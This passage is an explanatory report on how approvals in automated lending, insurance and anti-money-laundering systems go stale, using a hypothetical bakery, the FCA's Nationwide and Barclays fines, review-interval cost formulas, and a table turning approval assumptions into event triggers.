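# Detecting stale risk assumptions in automated decision systems after a client has been approved

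## What an approval assumes and how it goes out of date

Lenders, banks, insurers and public bodies use automated decision systems to decide how much to lend a client, whether to pay a claim, or how closely to watch an account. Some of these systems apply fixed rules, others compute a score from a statistical model, and the newest use language-model agents that read documents, call other software and carry out tasks in several steps. Many of the decisions come after a client has been approved. *Calculating optimal limits for transacting credit card customers* (2015) describes managers of card portfolios using models throughout a customer's life with the bank, first to decide whether to lend and how much, and later to choose who should get a higher limit or a different interest rate. *Automating Credit Card Limit Adjustments Using Machine Learning* (2025) proposes using machine-learning models,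 partly to adjust limits more often, for decisions that Venezuelan banks have traditionally left to committees. According to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), banks now let AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules.

At approval, the lender gathers evidence about the client, turns it into a score or rating, compares that with its policy, and stores a limit, a risk grade and a next review date in the client's record. From then on, the software mostly reads those stored values. When the client requests a payment, the software compares the amount with the limit. When cover comes up for renewal, an insurer's system applies the stored risk class. A bank's transaction monitor may set its alert thresholds from the client's grade at customer due diligence, the checks a financial firm uses to establish who a client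 is, what the client does and what crime risk follows. The policy envelope is the set of actions, amounts and conditions within which a system may act on a client without fresh approval.

This loop stores results but not the facts behind them. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that a check made only at approval does not retain the facts, policy and authority behind the decision, so there is nothing to compare the case with once it has changed.

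### A bakery with a £50,000 limit

A hypothetical wholesale bakery supplies cafés, hotels and shops. In March a lender approves it for a revolving limit of £50,000, so it can draw money, repay it and draw again up to that amount. The bakery's receipts average £40,000 a month with a standard deviation of £5,000, no buyer accounts for more than 30% of sales, and its other debts are below £30,000. An agent may raise the limit by 20%, to £60,000, without asking anyone. The next annual review is due the following March.

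In June one buyer becomes 60% of sales, while total receipts stay level. From September receipts fall to about £35,000 a month.

The June change is the more dangerous of the two, and a monitor that watches only total receipts will miss it. At approval, the largest buyer could have brought in at most £12,000 a month. Losing a buyer of that size would have left the bakery with £28,000 a month, and a fully drawn £50,000 limit would have equalled about 1.8 months of receipts. If a buyer who brings in 60% of receipts leaves, the bakery keeps £16,000 a month, and the same debt equals about 3.1 months of receipts. If the agent has also raised the limit by the 20% it is allowed, a fully drawn limit equals 3.75 months of receipts.

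### Which changes matter

A risk assumption is a statement about a client or situation that must be true for an approval to be justified, such as "no buyer accounts for more than 30% of sales." It becomes stale when it turns false and the system still acts as if it were true.

Many changes to a client's file don't invalidate the approval. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows this for AI agents by separating the evidence an agent observed, the decision it drew from that evidence, and the premises that must stay true for the decision to stand. In the paper's example, an agent proposes an £80 refund under a £100 limit and then waits for approval. The refund is still justified if the customer's display name changes or the limit drops to £90. It is no longer justified if the limit drops to £50 or another worker has already issued a refund. Ordinary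 version control would flag all four events because each changes the stored data.

A risk assumption is a premise on which the approval depends. The bakery can move to a new address or take on a new director without affecting its approval, unless the lender relied on those facts. The assumption about its largest buyer can also still hold when that buyer's share of sales rises from 22% to 28%. Muro's *After 'Allow'* gives a similar example, in which an approved payment to a supplier remains sound after the supplier replaces its chief executive, headquarters and brand, but a single fraud flag on the account would be enough to reopen the decision. Telling which changes matter requires a written record of the assumptions. Lyu and colleagues had developers specify the conditions by hand, but few credit files include such a list.

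### Age, and how long a belief has been wrong

Evidence age is the time since the facts behind a decision were last verified. *Information Latency* (Subedi and Shrestha, 2026) shows mathematically that it matters even when the original facts were exact and the decision-maker reasons perfectly, because the client keeps changing after the observation. For a quantity that changes randomly, such as a firm's financial strength, the variance of its current value around the best forecast grows at first in proportion to the age τ, as σ²τ, where σ² measures how fast the quantity moves. If the quantity tends to return to a long-run level at speed κ, the variance is (σ²/2κ)(1 − e^(−2κτ)), which rises more and more slowly towards a limit of σ²/2κ.

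Many risk assumptions are either true or false, and for these Subedi and Shrestha have a two-state version. Let a be the monthly rate at which a true assumption breaks and b the rate at which a broken one is restored. If the lender last saw it true τ months ago, the probability that it is false today is

a/(a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a + b)τ)).

If, for illustration, a is 0.02 and b is 0.03 among firms like the bakery, the chance that the assumption has failed is 5.6% three months after approval and 18% after twelve. These chances depend on the rates, which vary between facts about a client. A cash balance can go stale in a day and a date of birth never does, so one age limit for a whole file makes little sense. *Approved Too Late* (2026) found a similar spread in simulations of five self-adjusting systems unrelated to finance, where between 5.3% and 48.4% of verdicts had changed at the same age.

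The age of evidence also differs from how long a belief based on it has been wrong. In November the bakery's evidence is eight months old, but the 30% assumption has been false for five months, and the equally old figure for other debts may still be correct. Detection delay is the time from a real change in the client to when the system or its operator recognises it. If nobody checks before the March review, that delay is nine months for the dominant buyer and six for the fall in receipts.

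Fresher information does not always help clients. Subedi and Shrestha consider an insurer that could observe a policyholder's health in real time and reprice or cancel at the first bad sign. The policyholder would lose cover just when they needed it. In their stylised model, some delay can protect the client, but a rule limiting what the insurer may do with current information works at least as well.

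### Old record, old rating, old policy

Staleness can enter at three different points between the client and the action, and each calls for a different repair.

The record may be old. In July the lender's file on the bakery still holds the March sales ledger, because nobody has asked for a newer one. The agent finds the largest buyer below 30% in that ledger and raises the limit. The lender can fix this only by getting new evidence. *CONC 5.2A Creditworthiness assessment*, part of the UK Financial Conduct Authority's rules for consumer lending, allows lenders to reuse information from earlier dealings but says they should consider whether the passage of time has affected its validity. It also requires a new assessment before a significant increase in a credit limit, and counts small increases together from the last assessment. Those rules cover regulated consumer credit and may not bind a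 lender to a wholesale bakery, but the reason for adding up small increases applies to any policy envelope. Two rises of 10% take a £50,000 limit to £60,500, a total increase of 21%, which exceeds the agent's 20%.

A rating or limit can also be out of date because the lender never recomputed it after receiving a new record. Suppose the bakery uploads its June ledger on time. The 60% buyer is now in the lender's database, but the agent reads the risk grade, which dates from March. Asking the bakery for more documents would not help, because the lender already has the information and needs to recompute the grade. Banking supervisors have long known about this gap. The Basel Committee, a body of central banks and supervisors, put out a version of its *Principles for the management of credit risk* for consultation in February 2025. That version notes that exposure limits often depend partly on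 a borrower's internal rating. It calls for specific individuals to make sure that relevant information reaches those who assign the ratings, and for a new rating whenever a borrower's condition improves or deteriorates.

An outdated approval is hardest to notice when the facts and the rating are current but the policy's thresholds no longer match the risk. A second bakery, whose largest buyer accounts for 28% of sales, passes the lender's 30% ceiling every month on fresh evidence. If large buyers have begun to drop suppliers at short notice, 28% may now be as risky as 40% was when the lender chose that ceiling, which would make the approval out of date even though every control works as designed.

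*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in loan data. Scoring models trained on the American lender LendingClub's 2013 loans ranked its 2016 borrowers about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities were too low because the default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. If every borrower's odds of default had risen by the same factor, a lender that accepted predicted risks of up to 10% would have been accepting actual risks of up to about 15%. The data do not show why defaults rose, and a lender that monitored only the ranking would have had no reason to investigate.

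### The same problem outside lending

A 58-year-old client tells an automated investment service that retirement is nine years away, and the service builds a portfolio with 80% in shares. A year later the client loses their job and starts living on the savings. The service keeps rebalancing to 80%, so it buys more shares after each market fall even though the client now has to sell them.

Bhadane and colleagues describe an agent that handles insurance claims and needs a senior reviewer only for payouts of $5,000 or more. The agent approves a $4,800 payout, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but paying the claim on that approval would bypass the senior reviewer.

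A public benefits agency might base a household's monthly payment on one partner's wages. If the other partner finds work and the payments continue at the old rate, the household owes the agency the excess. If its rent goes up instead, the outdated record might leave the household underpaid.

### One client, the population or the model

The bakery's approval went stale because of a change in a single client. An approval can also go stale when the client hasn't changed, because the population around the client has changed or the organisation has altered its own software. Statisticians write X for the characteristics a model uses and Y for the outcome it predicts, such as default. Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the mix of characteristics in the population, while concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), how likely each outcome is for given characteristics.

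| What changed | One-line example |
|---|---|
| One client | A single buyer grows to 60% of the bakery's sales. |
| Covariate shift | Firms with a dominant buyer go from 10% of the lender's clients to 30%. |
| Concept drift | Firms with a dominant buyer now default at a rate of 28%, up from 12%. |
| The model itself | A supplier updates its language model, and the same sales ledger now produces a different rating. |

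The two middle rows of the table can produce the same overall default rate. Suppose that firms without a dominant buyer default at 4% throughout. The lender's overall default rate then rises from 4.8% to 6.4% under both the covariate shift (30% of clients at 12%, the rest at 4%) and the concept drift (10% of clients at 28%, the rest at 4%). Under covariate shift, every individual estimate is still right, but the lender has more risky clients than it planned for. Under concept drift, its estimate for every firm with a dominant buyer is less than half of the true risk, and limits based on that estimate are too high. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) separates such causes by elimination. When a credit model gets worse at telling good borrowers from bad, the framework tests whether a changed portfolio mix and then covariate shift can explain the loss.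 It attributes what remains to the model's own decay, which is consistent with concept drift.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) notes that covariate shift is visible in the input data immediately, whereas detecting concept drift requires outcomes. Both kinds of measurement can miss a change in a single client, because one bakery among 10,000 borrowers barely changes the portfolio's averages.

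Changes to the model used to be rare and deliberate. A February 2026 article from GARP, the Global Association of Risk Professionals, argues that traditional model-risk controls assumed periodic review, a stable form of model and clearly bounded uses, and that agents strain all three assumptions. With an agent, the bakery's rating could change overnight even if the bakery, its buyers and the credit policy stayed the same.

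### Label delay

In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome used to check whether a prediction was right. Label delay is the time between a decision and that outcome. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) defines it as the label's arrival time minus the case's arrival time, and distinguishes immediate labels (a difference of zero), delayed labels and labels that never arrive. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) uses flights as an example, because nobody can check a prediction that a flight will be late until the plane has landed. Lending also has labels that never arrive, because a bank does not find out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

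*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the wait for outcomes in finance at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. Part of the wait comes from how the outcome is defined. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), which uses data from the lender Nykredit, follows banking regulation in counting a borrower as defaulted if default occurs within the next 12 months. A lender may therefore learn of a default in the second month, but must wait the full year to confirm that a borrower has not defaulted.

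A model's prediction from the bakery's March facts cannot get a clean label until the following March, and a prediction from the June facts cannot get one until the following June. This delay makes it hard to find out whether the lender's thresholds and model still fit the risk. It matters much less for finding out whether the bakery still meets its conditions, because the lender could check the buyer's share of sales in a ledger in June. The label would not reveal that share anyway. If the bakery makes every payment through to March, the lender's data will record a good outcome even though the approval had rested on a false assumption for nine months.

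## Why periodic review misses changed clients, and how to set its interval

A periodic review is a recheck of a client on a fixed date, whatever has happened since the last one. Firms like these reviews because they can schedule them, staff them and show an auditor that they took place. But clients can change at any time, and two fines that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) imposed in 2025 show several ways a firm can miss the change. Both cases concern money laundering rather than credit, and neither involved an AI agent. The firms monitored payments with rule-based software and left the judgement to staff. In both cases, though, a risk rating from the start of the relationship still affected how closely the firm watched the client years later.

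### Nationwide: a monthly check and an eight-day fraud

In December 2025 the FCA fined Nationwide Building Society, a British mutual lender with about 18 million customers, £44.1 million for weak money-laundering controls between October 2016 and July 2021. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) to Nationwide describes a "Customer A", who opened a first account in 2014, declared an income of £80,000 and received a standard risk rating. Customer A's basic current account had very little activity before March 2020. It then received £1.35 million over 13 months, followed by £26.01 million in eight days, from fraudulent claims on the government's furlough scheme, which paid employers to keep their staff during the pandemic.

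Nationwide's monitoring software ran once a month, on the previous month's transactions, and staff then had 20 working days to investigate an alert. A payment on the first of the month could therefore go about 30 days without an alert and another four weeks without being investigated. An eight-day burst of payments that starts on a random day of a 30-day month has roughly a 73% chance of ending before the software next runs. In Customer A's case, the software flagged the last four deposits, each above £6 million, at the start of the following month. By then the tax authority, HMRC, had found the fraud itself and begun to freeze the accounts. HMRC recovered £26.54 million, but about £820,000 had already gone.

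Consultants had advised Nationwide in August 2020 to consider running its rules daily or weekly. A daily run would have cut the wait for an alert to a day at most, but not the time allowed for investigation. The rules also had gaps. The one that referred payments above £1 million to the financial crime team did not cover BACS, the British payment system that carried the furlough money.

Batch delay explains why nobody stopped the £26 million in those eight days, but not why the account was still open. In July 2020 Nationwide's systems had linked Customer A to a suspected fraud network, but a reviewer judged the resulting internal report not suspicious. Internal auditors raised the account again in December, and Nationwide alerted the authorities in January 2021 but did not restrict the account. When call-centre staff reported Customer A in March, the financial crime team took no further action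 because an internal rule made a second report within three months unnecessary. Nationwide then let Customer A open three savings accounts, one of them two days after the first of the very large payments. Nationwide had the information it needed, but nothing connected it to what the client was allowed to do.

Nationwide's software systems were similarly disconnected. From July 2019 Nationwide collected fuller information from new customers and from existing ones who wanted another product. This information did not enter the risk-rating system until August 2020 and did not affect anyone's score until April 2021, 21 months after collection began. In a separate case, a customer with a declared income of £37,500 received two payments of £40,000 and one of £50,000. The monitoring software raised no alert because it had no access to declared incomes. Nationwide had records of both the income and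 the payments, so it could have caught the mismatch without asking the customer anything.

Nationwide's policy from October 2018 called for periodic reviews every two years for high-risk customers, every three for standard-risk and every five for low-risk. In November 2019 Nationwide extended the standard-risk interval to five years. But it had no system for carrying out these reviews for most customers, and outside reviewers found in 2020 and 2021 that existing customers below the high-risk grade were getting none. The case is therefore poor evidence of how much a working timetable would have caught. Such a timetable would have been unlikely to catch the eight-day burst, since a three-yearly review has a 0.7% chance of falling within any given eight days, but it might have done better with the 13 months before.

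### Barclays: a client who outgrew a low rating

In July 2025 the FCA fined Barclays £39.3 million over one corporate client, the gold business Stunt & Co. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) to Barclays, Stunt & Co applied for an account in January 2015 with an expected turnover of £3 million and no trade outside the EU. Barclays rated it low risk. That July a jewellery firm, Fowler Oldfield, began sending Stunt & Co money, £8.9 million in the first eleven weeks. At a meeting on 8 October Stunt & Co told Barclays that its plan to buy gold directly from African suppliers had not worked and that it had formed a joint venture with Fowler Oldfield. Barclays now knew that the client's business model and turnover had both changed, but it took no immediate steps to check the new arrangement and did not reconsider the rating.

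In January 2016, Barclays began a review outside the normal cycle. Its financial crime staff had asked for one after press reports questioned where the owner's wealth came from. The manager responsible for the account worked out that Fowler Oldfield was sending between £300,000 and £900,000 a day. That implied a turnover of £150 million to £200 million a year, at least 50 times the figure on the application. The manager described the risk of criminal money in the account as "medium", citing mitigating factors that the bank had not verified. Barclays asked for evidence about the owner's wealth and about Fowler Oldfield's own checks, received inadequate answers, and closed the review a year later with the rating still at low.

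Between July 2015 and August 2016, Stunt & Co received £46.8 million from Fowler Oldfield, which the FCA considers the proceeds of crime. In March 2025, a court convicted two Fowler Oldfield directors of money laundering. It acquitted Stunt & Co's owner on the basis that he neither knew nor suspected that the money was criminal.

Barclays rarely lacked information. In August 2016 one of its teams received a law enforcement request stating that Fowler Oldfield was under investigation for suspected money laundering and naming Stunt & Co as a main recipient of its transfers. Another team opened an inquiry into Stunt & Co in September but never saw that request. It reported in March 2017 that the transactions were consistent with what the bank knew about the client. By then the bank knew about the joint venture, so payments that contradicted the original application matched the current file.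 A reviewer who compares a client's behaviour with the latest description of that client can miss a change of any size if somebody has already recorded it. To catch such a change, the reviewer has to compare the behaviour with what the approval assumed.

Frequent recalculation didn't help either. Barclays' scoring tool produced a new score for each corporate client every month from four components: product, geography, industry and entity. But the bank had classified Stunt & Co as retail jewellery, although the application listed gold refining and trading. Within weeks, the client also contradicted the form's statement about trade within the EU. Police raids and a series of court orders did not change the client's rating. It rose only once in six years, to medium in March 2019, because the bank had raised the product risk score for the client's US dollar account.

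When a firm sets review dates by risk rating, a client with a wrongly low rating gets the longest interval, which delays the review that could correct the rating. Barclays rated Stunt & Co as low risk, so it carried out no periodic review in 2018 or 2019, even though a court froze the company's accounts in August 2018. A high-risk client would have had a review every year. At Nationwide, only about 2,000 of 18 million customers had a high rating in 2020. A better rating tool later identified more than 18,000 others as potentially high risk, and further checks confirmed that some of them were.

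### How many clients have changed unnoticed

A firm can estimate how much staleness its timetable allows, even on the generous assumption that every review works. Suppose that a risk assumption breaks at an average rate of λ times a year, stays broken until the next review, and that the review always finds and repairs it. The chance that the assumption has failed by time t after a review is 1 − e^(−λt), which is the two-state formula from the previous section with no restoration. If review dates are spread evenly over a large portfolio, the time since a client's last review is equally likely to be anything between 0 and the interval T. Averaging over that range gives the share of clients with an unnoticed change at a random moment:

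(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT).

With one change per ten client-years, so that λ = 0.10, the results are as follows.

| Review interval | Clients with an unnoticed change | Average wait before a review finds it | Reviews a year per 10,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.8% | 6 months | 10,000 |
| 3 years | 13.6% | 19 months | 3,333 |
| 5 years | 21.3% | 32 months | 2,000 |

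The average wait is slightly longer than half the interval because it starts at the first break after a review. When λT is small, the share of approvals that are stale is close to λT/2, so halving the interval roughly halves that share and doubles the review work.

We can also use the formula to estimate the effect of the circularity at Barclays. If a client's circumstances change at a rate of 0.5 a year and the firm reviews it annually, its approval would rest on a false assumption 21% of the time. If the firm wrongly rates the client as low risk and reviews it every five years, this rises to 63%.

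To use the formula, a firm needs λ, which it can estimate from its own reviews. If a proportion p of files have a broken assumption after T years, λ is about −ln(1 − p)/T. For a lender that finds a problem in 14% of files after three years, λ is about 0.05 a year. A firm that never reviews its low-rated clients can't estimate λ for them this way, and using the rate from its high-rated clients would be a guess.

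Some changes also reverse before the next review. The previous section used an illustrative firm whose assumption breaks at a rate of 0.02 a month and recovers at 0.03. Over a year, 21.3% of such firms break the assumption at least once, but only 18.0% are in breach on the review date. An annual review that checks only the client's current position would therefore pass about 15% of the firms that had been in breach. With reviews every three years, it would pass about 35% of them. A reviewer can catch some of these cases by asking for statements or ledgers for the whole period instead of just the latest one, but only after the period of risk has passed.

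### The cheapest interval

Reviews cost money, so the best interval is longer than the shortest possible one. Let c be the cost of one review and L the firm's expected yearly loss while a change goes unnoticed. For the bakery, L might be £4,000, which assumes that the change raises the yearly chance of default by eight percentage points on a fully drawn £50,000 limit and that a default wipes out the whole debt.

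The yearly cost per client has two parts. Reviews cost c/T. Unnoticed changes cost L times the stale share, which for small λT is about λLT/2. The total is

c/T + λLT/2.

Lengthening the interval reduces the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + λL/2, to zero gives the interval with the lowest total cost:

T* = √(2c/(λL)).

With a review cost of £150, a change rate of 0.05 a year and a loss of £4,000 a year, the interval T* is 1.2 years. For a client with ten times the exposure, the loss is £40,000 a year and T* is 0.39 years, or a little under five months. The interval shrinks by a factor of √10 rather than 10 because each extra review reduces the expected loss by less than the one before.

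The total cost changes little near its minimum. It is £245 a year with a review every 1.2 years and £250 with an annual review. Doubling or halving the best interval raises the cost by only 25%. Since T* depends on the square root of λ, a lender's estimate of the change rate can be wrong by a factor of four without raising the cost by more than that. A rough estimate of λ is therefore enough to choose between reviewing this client every year and every five years, which would cost about £490 a year.

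An annual review of the bakery is therefore close to the cheapest schedule, but it would leave the dominant buyer unnoticed for nine months. Under the formula, such delays are acceptable whenever shorter intervals would cost more than they save. A lender that finds nine months too long needs a cheaper way to detect the change, because each extra review costs £150 and most clients won't have changed.

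### Where the approximation fails

The square-root formula relies on λT/2 being close to the true stale share. That breaks down when clients change quickly or reviews are expensive relative to the loss. Using the full expression for the stale share, the cheapest interval satisfies

1 − (1 + λT)e^(−λT) = λc/L.

The left-hand side can never reach 1, so if c is L/λ or more, no review interval saves more than it costs. This is because the next break comes an average of 1/λ years after a review, and each of those years is worth L. Suppose λ is 0.5, L is £100 and a review costs £150. The square-root formula gives an interval of 2.4 years, which actually costs about £104 a year. The exact answer is 5.4 years, which costs about £93 a year. Never reviewing the client would cost at most £100 a year, less than using the square-root formula's interval.

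A more serious problem is that the formula assumes losses build up steadily while the change goes unnoticed. Customer A's £26 million arrived in eight days. When money moves that fast, a review helps only if it happens before the money leaves, and an annual review has about a 2% chance of falling within an eight-day window. Reviewing every client every eight days would ensure a review in that window, but it would cost more than £6,800 per client a year. No bank would pay that, so it is better to check each large payment as it arrives.

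Assuming that every review succeeds is also too optimistic. If each review finds an existing change with probability q, independently of the others, the average wait for detection rises from T/2 to T(1/q − 1/2). At q = 0.5, that is three times as long. The cheapest interval for the bakery falls from 1.2 years to about eight and a half months, and the total cost rises from £245 to £424. Improving the review can therefore be worth more than repeating it. Independence is also an optimistic assumption, since a reviewer who sees that the last three colleagues passed a file may give it less attention. The 2016 Barclays review produced no new rating even though the reviewers had the turnover figure, so running it twice as often might have achieved little.

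Finally, a constant λ means that clients change independently and at a steady pace. In a recession or a pandemic, many change in the same month. A lender with a five-year cycle reviews only one client in 60 each month, so its stale share can jump far above the long-run average and take years to come down. An annual average gives very little information about that peak, when the lender's losses may be largest.

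### Which clients to review more often

Search engines have the same scheduling problem. They keep copies of web pages that change without notice, and they have limited capacity to revisit those pages. In *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina worked out how to divide that capacity to keep as much of the copy as possible up to date. Their formula for the up-to-date share under evenly spaced visits is (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT), which is one minus the stale share above.

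They found that even spacing works best. If a page changes once a day on average and the program visits it once a day, the copy is current 63% of the time with regular visits but only 50% with visits at random times. A common shortcut is to refresh a client's file whenever the client applies for something new, but to the lender those dates are close to random. At a change rate of 0.10 and an average gap of five years, random timing raises the stale share from 21% to 33%. The real figure could be higher, since some clients never apply for anything again. Nationwide's fuller checks from July 2019 worked this way, and they reached about 5% of its customers in the first year.

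Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that when pages change at different rates, visiting them all equally often always keeps more of the copy current than visiting each in proportion to how often it changes. Suppose that one page changes nine times a day, another changes once, and the program can make only one visit. Visiting the slow page keeps its copy current for an expected quarter of a day, while visiting the fast page does so for only 1/36 of a day, because that page will soon change again. If five pages change one, two, three, four and five times a day and the program can make five visits, the best allocation is 1.15, 1.36, 1.35 and 1.14 visits to the first four pages and none to the fastest.

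A lender that copied this rule would stop reviewing its most volatile clients, which would usually be absurd. The rule counts every out-of-date page as equally bad, but a volatile borrower may also be the one with the most at stake. The cost formula accounts for this by making the number of reviews rise with the square root of λL, so a client who changes four times as often should get twice as many reviews if the stakes are equal. Giving up on reviews, as the search engine does with its fastest-changing page, makes sense only when a review costs more than L/λ. For a fact such as a daily cash balance, the lender would then replace reviews with a live feed from the client's bank.

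The best timetable also depends on what the firm wants to minimise. When Cho and Garcia-Molina minimised how long each copy had been wrong, instead of how many copies were wrong, the best allocation for the same five pages ranged from 0.84 visits for the slowest-changing page to 1.09 for the fastest. The fastest now received the most visits, but only about 30% more than the slowest. A lender whose losses grow with every month of delay is closer to this second case, so its review frequency should vary less between clients than their change rates do.

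All of this assumes that changes arrive at random and at a steady average rate. Cho and Garcia-Molina tested that assumption by visiting about 720,000 pages on 270 popular websites every day for four months in 1999, and the gaps between changes fitted it well. Their data didn't cover borrowers or policyholders. Unlike a visit to a web page, a review of a company's accounts also can't show for certain whether anything has changed.

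*A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) recounts how researchers found an efficient way to calculate the best fixed crawling rate for each page, but the resulting total workload was uneven. This is a problem because a crawler needs enough capacity for its busiest moment. Review teams face the same problem when a lender signs up thousands of clients in one campaign and gives them all a twelve-month interval. The lender can keep these reviews from falling due together by spreading the first review dates over the year, as long as it moves dates earlier rather than later.

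### When asking more often gives worse answers

An automated investment adviser has to ask a person for information, and the answer may depend on the day, so an extra consultation may not improve accuracy as an extra visit does for a search engine. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) models this problem mathematically. The adviser needs to know the client's risk aversion, meaning how much return the client would give up to avoid losses. It can observe the markets and the state of the economy, but it learns about personal shocks, such as a change in income, only when it consults the client. Clients in the model overreact to recent returns, reporting more caution than they feel after poor returns and less after good ones.

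Waiting longer between consultations has two opposite effects. The adviser becomes more likely to miss a personal shock, but good and bad months partly cancel out, so the client's answer is less distorted. Let φ be the number of months between consultations, p the monthly chance of a personal shock, s the typical size of that shock, σ the monthly volatility of the market, and β the strength of the client's overreaction. Write q for p(φ − 1)/2, roughly the average chance that a shock has occurred since the last consultation. The model's approximate error in the client's risk tolerance is then

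√(2/π) × [(1 − q) × βσ/√φ + q × √(β²σ²/φ + s²)].

The first term in the brackets is the error from overreaction when nothing else has changed. The second is the error when the adviser has also missed a shock. The factor √(2/π) converts a standard deviation into an average absolute error.

With some of the paper's illustrative values (a 5% monthly chance of a shock, a shock size of 0.64, market volatility of 20% a year and β = 4), the average error is about 18% if the adviser consults the client every month, about 12% if every four months, and about 18% again if once a year. Capponi and colleagues prove that a single best interval always exists when both problems are present. It is longer if clients overreact more or markets are more volatile, and shorter if personal shocks are more frequent or larger. If clients never overreacted, the adviser should consult them at every opportunity.

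The paper derives its best interval from a model and does not test it on real clients. It does point to a similar practice at the American robo-adviser Wealthfront, which at the time allowed one change of risk score a month and suggested that people who attempted more than three in a year try another manager. The result applies to what clients say about their own attitudes and expectations, but not to documents such as bank statements, which are no less accurate if the lender asked for one last month. The 58-year-old in the previous section who lost a job therefore needs a short interval for income and a longer one for appetite for risk, and a single annual questionnaire won't suit either.

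### What the law requires

Some jurisdictions set a maximum interval for anti-money-laundering checks. Regulation 2024/1624 (European Union, 2024) requires firms to update customer information at least every year for higher-risk clients who are subject to enhanced checks, and at least every five years for everyone else. Firms must also review the information when a client's relevant circumstances change, even if the next scheduled update is years away. The regulation is already law but does not apply until 10 July 2027, according to the compliance software company Vestlane (2026).

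The detailed rules are not yet final. Springlex's *Article 23 Customer identification data updates in low-risk situations* reproduces a draft standard that applies the five-year limit even to a low-risk client with no change of circumstances, triggering event or unusual transactions. In June 2026 the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) opened its *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring of a business relationship* (2026), part of which covers keeping customer information up to date. The legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the draft calls for both periodic and event-driven reviews. PayTechLaw's *AMLA Consults on Guidelines for the Ongoing Monitoring of Business Relationships* (2026) gave the last quarter of 2026 as the expected date for the final version. The one-year and five-year limits were not open to consultation, because the regulation fixes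 them.

The US customer due diligence rule, by contrast, contains no general requirement to update customer information on a continuous or periodic schedule, according to August 2020 guidance from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that writes the rule. A bank must update the information when normal monitoring turns up a change that matters to the client's risk. Many banks set their own intervals anyway. Britain also left the choice to firms during the period covered by the Nationwide case, so the FCA measured Nationwide against the two-, three- and five-year intervals in the firm's own policy.

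A legal maximum is a poor guide to the right interval. At a review cost of £150 and a change rate of 0.05, five years is the cheapest choice only if an unnoticed change costs about £280 a year. That may be realistic for a dormant savings account, but hardly for a business with a large credit line. Legal maximums also concern customer information for anti-money-laundering purposes, so meeting them doesn't show that a lender's credit limits still make sense.

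### Keeping a fixed date as a backstop

A firm might prefer to rely on event triggers alone if periodic review is slow, expensive and easy to get wrong. An event trigger is a rule that starts a recheck when a specified signal arrives, such as a new dominant buyer in the sales ledger. There is a reasonable case for this approach, which is close to the American position. Most scheduled reviews find nothing, clients dislike sending the same documents again, and checking unchanged files leaves staff less time for the ones that changed.

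A trigger can respond only to a signal that somebody anticipated and connected to it. Barclays' procedures from November 2015 listed a significant spike or sustained increase in turnover among the events that could prompt a recheck. The following month Stunt & Co received £1 million in a single payment, ten times the largest earlier payment from the same source, and no alert followed. When a trigger fails in this way, the client looks the same on the screen as one who hasn't changed. A fixed review date limits how long that can last before somebody at least opens the file.

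Good triggers justify a longer interval. If they catch a share g of changes immediately, the periodic review only has to find the rest, and the cheapest interval becomes √(2c/((1 − g)λL)). For the bakery, triggers that catch 75% of changes would double it, from 1.2 years to 2.4. They would have to catch about 94% before the five-year European maximum became the cheapest choice. A lender that has just installed its triggers cannot yet know whether they are that good, so it should lengthen the interval gradually.

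The backstop also needs to be independent of the information it is meant to check. If the client's rating alone sets the review date, a wrong rating can postpone the review indefinitely, so every client should have a maximum review interval. The reviewer should obtain new evidence for the assumptions behind the original approval, because rereading the file would repeat any errors in it. The reviewer should also record whether the review found a change that no trigger had reported. If 1,000 reviews find 30 such changes, the lender can make a first estimate of how many changes its triggers miss and use the 30 examples to write better triggers.

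## Turning the assumptions behind an approval into event triggers

An event trigger responds only to signals that somebody anticipated, so the lender has to decide what to look for. It is better to start from the approval than from the alerts that data vendors sell, because starting from the alerts would lead the lender to monitor whatever is easy to buy. The lender can write down each risk assumption behind the approval and look for a signal that would show that assumption failing.

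Each assumption needs six further entries: the evidence for it, the date somebody last verified it, an observable signal, the threshold at which that signal starts a recheck, an expiry time, and the action to take if the assumption fails. The expiry time is how long the lender may rely on the assumption without fresh evidence.

### The bakery's assumptions

| Assumption | Evidence | Verified | Signal | Threshold | Expires after | Action if it fails |
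|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts average about £40,000 a month | Bank statements | March | Monthly total paid into the account | Three-month average below £36,000 | 45 days | Recalculate the limit |
| No buyer accounts for more than 30% of sales | Sales ledger | March | Largest buyer's share in each monthly ledger | Above 30% | 45 days | Block increases and reassess the limit |
| Other debts are below £30,000 | Credit-bureau file | March | Bureau alert on new borrowing | Total of £30,000 or more | 90 days | Block increases and ask for loan statements |
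| The company is solvent and trading | Company register | March | Insolvency or dissolution notice | Any notice | 30 days | Stop new drawings |

The lender approved the bakery based on the assumptions in the first three rows. The fourth assumption is so obvious that a credit officer might never write it down. The thresholds and expiry times are illustrative.

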